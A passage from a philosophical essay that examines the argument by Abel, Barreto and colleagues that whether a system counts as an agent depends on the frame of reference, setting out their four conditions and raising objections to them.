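These disagreements may have no single right answer. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system is an agent depends on the frame of reference. They start from four conditions for agency, based largely on Barandiaran's account, and argue that whether a system meets each one depends on the choice of frame.

- **A boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the environment.
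- **Being the source of its actions.** Kenton and colleagues themselves say that their test depends on which variables the diagram includes.
- **A goal.** Any system fits some goal. We could say that a rock wants to roll downhill, or that it wants to convince everyone that it is a rock. Some further principle has to tell us which goals are meaningful.
- **Adaptation.** A policy that maps what a system sees to what it does can count as adaptive, because its output changes with its input, or as fixed, because the same input always produces the same output.

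A frame is a set of choices on all four points. Abel and colleagues conclude that if each condition depends on the frame, agency does too. They present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work.

Their view fits the clockwork mouse and the language model that tries something new halfway through a conversation, since each changes its policy under one description but not another. In both cases, people can agree on all the physical facts and still disagree about whether the system adapted.

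One objection is that this leaves no right answer about whether a system is an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson make a complaint about other accounts that also applies here: if we ascribe agency whenever an observer can identify a preferred state, we can no longer separate a system's own standards from those its users impose. If the choice of frame really is arbitrary, as Abel and colleagues say, a company could choose a frame in which its program is not an agent, and a critic could choose another in which it is, without either being mistaken.

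The comparison with physics is also weaker than it looks. Whether a train is moving depends on a frame of reference, but physicists can specify the frame without mentioning the train's speed, and they have rules for converting speeds from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues' frames include a principle for deciding whether a system has a meaningful goal and a choice of what counts as meaningful adaptation. These choices largely settle whether the system is an agent, so the claim that agency depends on a frame comes close to the claim that whether something is an agent depends on what we mean by "agent".

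Even so, having to choose a frame doesn't make the choice arbitrary. Whether a child is tall depends on whom we compare her with, but comparing her with other children her age is more informative than comparing her with giraffes. Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and mention predictive or explanatory power as one possibility.

We could also ask how much the answer changes from one reasonable frame to the next. The controller that adds up past errors changes its policy in some frames but not in others. But a person who learns that the hot and cold taps have swapped places will start turning the other one, whether we divide her life into minutes, days or weeks.
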